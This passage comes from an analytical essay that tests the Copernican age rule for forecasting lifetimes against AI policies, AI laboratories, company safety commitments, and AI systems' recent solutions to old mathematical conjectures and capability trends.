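| 30 October 2024 | 366 days | 18% | 42–54% |
| 6 November 2024 | 373 days | 17% | 80% |
| 19 January 2025 | 447 days | 0.2% | higher still |

Trump's victory raised the informed estimate to 80 per cent, while the rule's figure fell slightly because the order was a week older and the deadline a week closer. If Kamala Harris had won, the order would probably have survived and 18 per cent would have looked like the better forecast, so the outcome alone does not show which method is better. The rule's weakness is that its estimate would have been 18 per cent even with no election coming.

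### Seventy-eight endings in one day

Trump revoked the AI order in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which cancelled 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda. Of these 78 actions, 44 dated from 2021 and 17 were less than three weeks old. The oldest had been in force for exactly four years and the youngest for four days. Under the Copernican rule, the day before the revocation, the oldest had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of ending within a day and the youngest had a 25 per cent chance.

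In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) applied survival analysis to the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, and explained how long orders last by their own features and by later changes in the political climate. Nearly a quarter of the revocations in that data came from one 1986 order, in which Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 old orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. Those orders had stopped mattering years before they formally ended, so their recorded lifespans are too long, and a life table would not have corrected this.

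Revoking an order also doesn't end everything it started. Agencies had already frozen work on the previous administration's AI policies within days, according to an advocacy group's director cited by Fortune (2025). But the Commerce Department kept the US AI Safety Institute, which it had set up to test advanced models. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and its researchers were still testing companies' models a year later.

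### Sixteen policies

The table lists sixteen well-known AI policies in force on 1 January 2025, from the oldest to the youngest. It gives the Copernican chance that each would end by 5 December 2026, 703 days later. It dates the EU AI Act from August 2024, when the act came into force, although its first provisions applied only from February 2025.

| Policy | In force since | Copernican chance of ending | What had happened by December 2026 |
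|---|---|---|---|
| US order on leadership in AI (Trump) | February 2019 | 25% | unchanged |
| Illinois law on AI in video job interviews | January 2020 | 28% | unchanged |
| US order on government use of AI (Trump) | December 2020 | 32% | unchanged |
| New York City law on hiring software | January 2023 | 49% | unchanged |
| China's rules on synthetic media | January 2023 | 49% | unchanged |
| China's interim rules on generative AI | August 2023 | 58% | unchanged |
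| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 60% | rewritten |
| US Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | October 2023 | 62% | revoked, January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | 62% | renamed, June 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | 62% | renamed, February 2025 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 65% | rewritten |
| US budget office memo on agencies' use of AI | March 2024 | 72% | replaced, April 2025 |
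| Utah's AI Policy Act | May 2024 | 74% | amended and extended |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 75% | rewritten |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | 82% | amended, 2026 |
| US national security memorandum on AI (Biden) | October 2024 | 91% | new memorandum on the subject, June 2026 |

The rule's probabilities add up to between nine and ten endings. The actual number depends on what counts as an end. Only Executive Order 14110 ended without a direct successor. The budget office replaced its memo, and a presidential memorandum on AI and national security that Trump issued on 5 June 2026, described by the law firm Paul Weiss, can count as a replacement for Biden's. The next table shows how the rule's Brier score changes with the definition. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent for every policy would score 0.25.

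| What counts as an end | Policies that ended | Brier score of the Copernican rule |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked with no direct successor | 1 | 0.37 |
| Also replaced | 3 | 0.29 |
| Also renamed | 5 | 0.26 |
| Also rewritten or amended | 10 | 0.13 |

Under the first three definitions, the rule does worse than answering 50 per cent every time. Under the last it does well, because the ten youngest policies all changed in some way and the six oldest did not. This makes sense for early drafts such as the three company frameworks, which their writers revised as they learned more. An age rule may therefore be a fair guide to which AI policies governments and companies will soon revise, but a poor guide to which will disappear.

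The sample is too small and too loosely chosen to support more than that. Its endings were also linked, since four of the five policies that were revoked, replaced or renamed were the only four on the list from the Biden administration. On 1 January 2025, forecasters already knew that Trump would take office in less than three weeks. A forecaster who gave those four policies an 80 per cent chance of ending and the other twelve 10 per cent would have scored 0.07 under the third definition. But these percentages are easy to choose in hindsight, and the same forecast would have scored 0.32 if amendments counted as endings, much worse than the age rule.

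How institutions are counted matters as much here as it does for empires. The British institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce and has changed its name three times since. Counting each name as a new institution gives Britain four in under two years, while ignoring the name changes gives it one, which was 20 months old on the date of the survey.

A list compiled on one date also misses anything that began and ended before then. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of advanced chips and of the most capable models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to a blog essay in the Harvard Law Review. The administration promised a replacement but gave no form or date for one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion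 Rule*.

Many of the American state and city laws on the list could now fall at once, whatever their ages. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an order of 11 December 2025 that tells the Justice Department and several other agencies to act against such laws. It followed failed attempts in Congress to attach a moratorium on state AI rules to other bills. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the laws will fall only if Congress or the courts act. Utah's act also has an expiry date, which legislators extended from May 2025 to July 2027.

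### The EU AI Act's deadlines

The EU AI Act's duties apply in stages. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. In 2026 the EU moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament voted for the change in June, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

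The official timetable was thus wrong by 16 months for one set of rules and by 12 for the other, but there had been warnings. Companies can show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which the European Commission had asked two standards bodies to write. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first such standard appeared only in October 2026. A forecaster who checked on the standards in the autumn of 2025, instead of relying on the dates in the law, could have expected a delay.

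An age rule can't forecast a delay of this kind, because the law did not end. In December 2026 the act is a little over two years and four months old, and the Copernican rule gives it a 41 per cent chance of ending before August 2028, when it is due to take full effect. That forecast is hard to take seriously, because repeal would need a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, which have just chosen to amend the act and keep it.

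Further delay or amendment is much more likely. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law requires too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only postponed the problem. If Raposo is right, the same pressure will return as the new dates approach.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

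Gott recommended his rule for cases like this one, where no government had done such a thing before and there were no records to consult. After one day the rule did badly, giving the controls only a 1 in 18 chance of lasting as long as they did. After a week it did well, with a median end date of 26 June and a 50 per cent interval, from 21 June to 10 July, that included the true end.

On 26 June the controls were two weeks old, and the rule put the chance of their ending within the next four days at 22 per cent. Better information was available by then. The government had imposed the controls after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic was training a new filter to block the technique. That day the government also let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. A forecaster who saw this partial approval would surely have given a higher figure.

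*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the episode turned a voluntary scheme into something close to a licence requirement. Trump had signed an order on 2 June under which companies would give the government early access to their most capable models, and the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The controls on Anthropic followed ten days later. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group, and the administration cleared it for wider release in early July. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework for the scheme but did not publish it.

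If Conner is right, one policy ended after 18 days and a broader one continued. An age rule is hard to apply to the broader policy, mainly because its end would be hard to date. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or who may see it, and they might not notice if the government stopped applying it. The starting date matters less, since counting from the order of 2 June gives a median end date of June 2027 and counting from the unpublished framework gives April 2027.

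The Copernican rule gives the scheme a 19 per cent chance of lasting until the next president takes office on 20 January 2029. The history of Executive Order 14110 suggests that a president's AI policy is in most danger when the other party takes over, which would put the scheme's chance of lasting until then well above 19 per cent. But a court could strike the scheme down, since export rules are a strained legal basis for controlling access to a model, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Congress could also replace the scheme with a law.

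### Three laboratories

OpenAI began in December 2015 and Anthropic in early 2021. Google DeepMind has at least three possible starting dates. Its founders set up DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it in January 2014, and in April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups. The table compares the Copernican rule with the survival rates of American businesses that opened in 1994.

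| Laboratory | Age in December 2026 | Copernican chance of lasting ten more years | Chance for a new business of that age |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 years | 52% | 61% |
| Anthropic | nearly 6 years | 37% | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, from 2010 | 16 years | 62% | 65% |
| Google DeepMind, from 2014 | nearly 13 years | 56% | 63% |
| Google DeepMind, from 2023 | 3.6 years | 26% | 48% |

Companies listed on a stock exchange have a nearly constant hazard, which would make the chance 56 per cent at every age. The life table and the listed companies therefore suggest that each laboratory has somewhat better than even odds, or slightly worse than even for Google DeepMind if its age is counted from 2023. None of these classes resembles the laboratories much. Most of the businesses that opened in 1994 were small shops, offices and restaurants, and a unit inside Google ends when Google's managers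 decide to reorganize it, whether or not it makes money.

Forecasters can learn more about the risk of a laboratory running out of money from its accounts. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. A company with such commitments depends on fast growth, new investors or suppliers who will renegotiate. OpenAI's suppliers have planned their own spending around these orders, so they have a reason to renegotiate rather than let it fail.

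Standard bankruptcy models give conflicting signals about fast-growing AI laboratories that lose money. Edward Altman's Z-score would probably classify one as distressed, because years of losses leave it with negative retained earnings. In Tyler Shumway's model, a large market value lowers the estimated risk of bankruptcy, and OpenAI's investors valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025. Both models are based on ordinary companies from earlier decades, none of which combined losses and a valuation on this scale.

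Takeovers are the most common end for a listed company, and the AI industry has had many. Some buyers have used deals that would not be recorded as deaths in a life table. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google with Character.AI in August. All three companies still existed afterwards, but the people who built their models had left. Elon Musk's xAI was less than three years old when it became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are now so expensive that few companies could buy them, and competition authorities would examine any attempt.

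Governments also pose a risk that has little to do with a laboratory's age or finances. Conner reports that the US Department of Defense has fought since February 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", separately from the export controls. Measures like these can drive away a laboratory's customers without closing it.

### What can end while the company survives

People who ask how long an AI laboratory will last often care more about its purpose, governance or safety work than about the company. All three have shorter records than the companies do.

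| What ended | Began | Ended | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI as a purely nonprofit laboratory | December 2015 | March 2019 | 3.2 years |
| OpenAI's capped-profit structure | March 2019 | October 2025 | 6.6 years |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | September 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months |
| Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6.7 years |

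The table contains only things that ended, so, like the list of departed FTSE 100 companies, it can't be used to estimate the hazard rate for safety teams or structures. It does show that a company's survival is weak evidence that its parts will survive. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI grew enormously but closed two safety teams and changed its legal form.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company gave the team four years to solve the problem and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. At the end of 2023 the team was 179 days old, and the Copernican rule gave a median end date of 27 June 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team in mid-May 2024, so in this one small comparison the rule was about six weeks out and the company's plan was more than three years out. A forecaster who followed the company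 would also have known that one of the team's two leaders had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, five days before Altman returned. The vote was a strong reason to doubt the plan, but it didn't suggest an end date.

The age of OpenAI's present governance structure is probably the wrong basis for estimating how long it will last. The company became a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025, with a nonprofit foundation holding about a quarter of it. The Copernican rule gives this structure a 48 per cent chance of ending within a year and a median end date of January 2028. But it is OpenAI's third structure in eleven years. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, which uses all three, gives a 23 per cent chance within a year and a median remaining life of nearly three years. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also negotiated conditions before allowing the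 latest change, and another change would probably involve them again, which is a reason to put the chance below 23 per cent.

The end of a mission is the hardest to date, because a company can keep the words and drop a commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counts as a surviving policy in the table of sixteen. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. In the February 2026 rewrite, it no longer promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. The central promise lasted less than two and a half years, although the document is more than three years old.

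## Plateaus and trends in AI capability

A plateau in AI capability has no official beginning or end, unlike a company's promise, which ends on the day the company drops it. Forecasters can measure a plateau by whether the best score on a test has stopped rising, or whether AI systems still can't do a named task, such as proving a particular conjecture. A trend is a steady rate of improvement, such as a fixed number of points a year.

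Under the Copernican rule, a score that hasn't risen for a year has even odds of staying flat for another year, a two-year-old trend has even odds of lasting another two, and a problem that has been open for eighty years has even odds of staying open for eighty more. Mathematical problems give the cleanest test of this rule because each has a known start date and, if it has been settled, a known end date. In 2026 AI systems began to settle old problems in large numbers.

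### How long conjectures stay open

In December 2010 New Scientist published a forecast by Rachel Courtland and Samuel Arbesman, who later studied the lifetimes of empires. They put the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024 at about 50 per cent. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. They based the forecast on how long it took to settle 18 earlier problems. A reader objected that they had counted only solved problems, the same mistake that made listed companies look short-lived.

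Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list. Mathematicians had settled 60 of them by January 2012. The waiting times were close to exponential, with a hazard of about 1 per cent a year and an average wait of 100 years. If that is right, the median further wait is 69 years, however long a conjecture has been open.

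| Age of the conjecture | Copernican median further wait | Median at 1% a year | Copernican chance of a solution within ten years | Chance at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 69 years | 50% | 10% |
| 70 years | 70 years | 69 years | 13% | 10% |
| 160 years | 160 years | 69 years | 6% | 10% |

The errors follow the same pattern as for empires. But the constant rate is tentative, as Hisano and Sornette stress. Three other distributions of quite different shapes fitted almost as well. The fit also depends on leaving out every wait of less than twenty years, so the first row of the table is an extrapolation. A conjecture usually becomes famous by resisting attempts to prove it, so one proved within a few years seldom gets onto a list. The real rate may therefore be higher for young conjectures than for old ones.

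The number of new mathematical conjectures grew by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in step with the world's population. More mathematicians pose more problems and presumably solve them faster, so a rate of solution measured over two centuries may not hold in the next decade. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the data were too few and the process too unsteady for a firm answer.

They nevertheless offered a best guess of 41 per cent for P versus NP being solved by 2024. That figure appears to leave out the problem's age. If the chance of a solution is 1 per cent a year, 41 per cent is the chance that a problem posed in 1971, as P versus NP was, is solved within 53 years. By 2012 it had already been open for 41 years, and the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was 11 per cent. The Copernican rule gave 23 per cent. P versus NP was still open when 2024 ended.

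Lists of solved problems can make typical waits look too short because they leave out problems that are still open. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The four earliest proofs came after waits of 60, 78, 8 and 24 years, which average less than half of the 100 years that Hisano and Sornette estimated with open problems included. Four cases are weak evidence, but the difference is in the expected direction.

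### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann posed a hypothesis about the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip of the plane, and the hypothesis is that they are all on the strip's centre line.

In January 2020 the Riemann Hypothesis had been unsolved for 160 years. The Copernican rule therefore gave a median solution date of 2180 and a 4 per cent chance of a solution by 20 November 2026. On that day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified both the statement and the proof, which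 several independently written checkers had accepted.

Events with a 4 per cent chance do happen, and the proof fell inside Gott's 95 per cent interval, which began in early 2024 and ran for more than 6,000 years. The constant rate of 1 per cent a year did only slightly better, giving a 7 per cent chance.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised informed forecasters too. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that prediction markets gave low odds. The hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. OpenAI had solved another, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Superforecasters then gave a 10 per cent chance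 that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Copernican rule, applied to the five that were left, gives about 2 per cent for the last three months of 2026. The superforecasters' estimate was better, but it still made the November proof look unlikely.

Crowd forecasts varied with the wording of the question. In June 2026 the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. That question requires an AI to work on its own and a journal to publish the result, and Alpöge's proof has so far met neither condition. On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which counts a solution by a human or an AI, 182 forecasters gave a 58 per cent chance.

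Anyone following work on the zeta function had two recent warnings that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be near. In August 2026 Claude raised a known lower bound on a related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Then in October an OpenAI model proved that no zeros lie in the outer eighth of the critical strip on either side. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had previously cleared more than a narrowing sliver. The mathematician Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving so strong a result without also proving the hypothesis. This was good reason to raise one's estimate of the chance of a proof. On the day Leech and colleagues published, the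 Copernican chance of a proof by 20 November was below one in a thousand.

Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier, and that they are still working through it. If the proof holds up, humans also solved the problem at about the same time as AI.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions, and how many edges one must follow to get from one corner to another. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). The question matters because the simplex method, a standard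 way of solving optimization problems, moves along edges from corner to corner.

Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's version in 2010 by constructing a polytope that needs 5 per cent more steps than the conjecture allows. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that attention then shifted to a weaker claim, that some polynomial in the two numbers (such as their product squared) always bounds the walk. Most researchers would not have bet on whether it was true. OpenAI's model found shapes that need more steps than any such bound allows.

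If the problem's age is counted from 1957, the rule in January 2020 gave it a 10 per cent chance of being resolved by the date it was. If the age is counted from 2010, the chance was about 40 per cent. Deciding whether the polynomial version was a new problem or a revision of the old one is the same kind of choice historians make when a dynasty changes.

The way the problem was settled counts against both figures. The mathematician Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010, and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a question about families of sets. Neither succeeded. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to both problems on the same day. Huiberts wrote that this had felt inevitable because the AI companies were advancing steadily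 through the field. She wrote this afterwards, so it isn't a forecast, but her reasoning rests on the progress of AI and ignores the age of the problem.

### A method that raises every hazard

Under the Copernican rule, a problem's yearly hazard is one divided by its age, or about 0.6 per cent for the Riemann hypothesis in 2020. Suppose that a new method multiplies the hazard of every open problem by k. The chance that a problem of age t stays open for another d years then falls from 1/(1 + d/t) to

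(1 + d/t)^(−k).

For the Riemann hypothesis to have had even odds of being resolved between January 2020 and November 2026, the multiplier k would have to be more than 16. No study of the previous 160 years could have produced that number, because the method did not exist. The multiplier also applies to all problems at once, so a forecaster who relies on their ages will be wrong about many of them at the same time.

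The six Millennium problems still open at the start of 2026 provide a small test of Copernican estimates. Using the whole list avoids picking famous problems after they have been solved. The Copernican chances for the six add up to an expected 0.13 solutions during the year, or less if the Navier-Stokes and Yang-Mills problems are dated from before the prize list of 2000. At least two were solved, which had a chance below 1 per cent under these estimates if the problems were independent.

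Larger collections show the same jump. The website erdosproblems.com lists about 1,000 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians had solved about 380 of them by September 2025, according to Tao's figures in The Decoder, and people, AI, or both together solved roughly 50 more during part of early 2026. At the old rate of 1 per cent a year, one would expect about six solutions in a whole year. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372. That is about 6 per cent of the 4,000, which would take six years at the old rate.

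These counts overstate how much difficulty AI has overcome, because some of the problems were open only because people had neglected them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites Erdős problem 397, which turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it. If so, an old problem can be easier than its age suggests, because people have avoided it for part of that time.

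But mathematicians had tried hard to solve some of the problems and failed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which a standard reference book, quoted by OpenAI, calls possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), whose contributors include the website's curator, describes most of the Erdős problems that AI had solved as obscure, but lists this one and two others as exceptions. In July Claude Fable 5 helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, as Fortune (2026) reported. Mathematicians had proved a conjecture of Erdős and Pál Turán on evenly spaced numbers only for three numbers in a row, in 2020, and the computer scientist Bill Gasarch expected them to manage perhaps four. OpenAI's model proved it for any length, as Gasarch (2026) reports in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*.

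Gasarch's post also describes a plateau in the best lower limit known for the number of colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. For nearly seventy years mathematicians knew only that the number was at least four and at most seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to five with a computer-assisted construction of 1,581 points. Eight years later, OpenAI's model raised it to six. Gasarch at first assumed that the model had searched for a bigger construction of the same kind, but it had taken a different approach. At the end of 2017, a forecaster going by the old limit's age would have given it even odds of lasting until the 2080s, but its age gave no sign of either advance.

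*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers in which AI did substantial work, identifies 717 records of named open problems, of which 103 remain open and 93 are partly resolved. An AI system assigned these labels from the papers' own descriptions, and people who fail to solve a problem seldom write a paper about it, so the share of successes is weak evidence of how often AI succeeds. The problems were posed across many decades, only 36 of them in 2026, which suggests that AI reaches old problems as well as recent ones.

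One remedy is to count a barrier's age from the arrival of the method that might break it. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the relevant barrier is "AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis" and its age runs from that month, the chance on 1 October 2026 that it would fall by 20 November was about 10 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent counting from 1859, when Riemann posed the hypothesis. But the starting date is easy to choose in hindsight, and counting from January 2026, when AI systems began to solve Erdős problems, gives 16 per cent.

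The problems that survive this wave should be harder on average than those that were solved, so the mixture mechanism will start again and may produce a new Lindy effect among them. For now, survival is weak evidence of difficulty. The average result in OpenAI's October batch took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so a problem that resisted one such attempt has not been tested much. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) made a similar point in September. The blog had predicted that nobody would solve P versus NP soon, and the reader asked why one should still expect that after Navier-Stokes.

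### Claims of a plateau

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had levelled off. GPT-4 was then twenty months old. Someone who dated the plateau from GPT-4's release and applied the Copernican rule would have expected it to last until mid-2026, and would have put the chance of its ending by 20 December 2024 at 6 per cent.

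On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had scored above 2 per cent. The plateau claim was mostly right about pre-training, but AI as a whole kept improving because laboratories had also begun to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. OpenAI had released a preview of its first model trained this way in September, two months before the reports.

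Forecasting tournaments recorded a plateau as it happened. The table gives the average score per question that Wilson reports for a team of leading AI bots against Metaculus's professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean that they did equally well.

| Period | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
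| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

After four quarters the bots were, if anything, further behind. In August 2025 de Neufville wrote that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and suggested that they might be the wrong tool. He withdrew that view a year later. The Copernican rule did reasonably well, since in mid-2025 it gave a year-old plateau even odds of ending within another year. Extrapolating a straight line from the first four scores would have done much worse.

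Extrapolating a different measure, scores on the ForecastBench benchmark, worked better still. According to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extended that trend had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By July 2026, several systems had matched the best humans on the benchmark.

### How long a trend lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. By the Copernican rule, this two-year-old trend had an even chance of lasting until September 2028, which would add about 28 points, and a one in three chance of lasting until September 2030.

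Two months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the trend line and five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Five points is more than four months of progress at the earlier rate. This could be the start of a faster trend or just one early release, and one score isn't enough to tell which. The rule gives only the probability that the trend will end, not whether progress would then speed up or slow down, which is what most people asking about a trend want to know.

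Individual models hold the record for much less time than the trend lasts. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and by 17 November Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The rule gives a record that is eight days old another eight days. A forecaster would do better to look at how often the laboratories release models and how much each release usually improves on the last.

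An earlier trend has already ended because progress sped up. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In October 2025 that trend was 19 months old, and the rule gave a 39 per cent chance that it would end within a year, so its end is not strong evidence against the rule. METR thinks that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with the research. If so, steady trends become harder to sustain as models improve, and the chance of one ending in a given year may rise with its age. METR's estimate draws on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge how strong the effect is.

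The age of a trend is also less certain than the age of a treaty. A trend's starting date is the point after which a straight line fits the data, and that point depends on how much error the analyst tolerates. Epoch AI's line and METR's comparison period begin six months apart and measure different things, so an age rule will give different estimates for the two.

### Forecasts from inputs

An informed forecast of AI progress can start from its inputs, but one based on chip sales alone would have wrongly predicted a marked slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capabilities index still rose steadily after September 2024, and Anthropic's models improved faster than before.

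Better algorithms probably account for much of the difference. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of the computing power used to train the company's models were usually too high. Algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, according to an outside estimate from 2025.

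As a rough calculation, if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, their combined growth is 15-fold. If computing power stopped growing, the total would still grow sixfold a year, about two thirds of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. Growth would probably slow more than that, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Chip sales are also only a proxy for the computing power used in training.

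Energy supply is the earliest warning sign of a limit. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Sites of that size need grid connections, generators and buildings that take a long time to plan, so a forecaster can see roughly how much capacity will exist a year or two ahead. This is the closest equivalent in AI to a treaty's expiry date. But power is only one input, and a new method can offset a shortage, as reasoning models did when gains from pre-training slowed.

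Forecasts from inputs are much weaker for specific tasks. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of a typical result in OpenAI's October batch at very roughly $100 to $1,000. Such prices let one estimate how many open problems will receive a serious attempt next year, but not which of them will be solved. OpenAI's result on the zeta function did not come from the batch's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume that it took far more than three hours.
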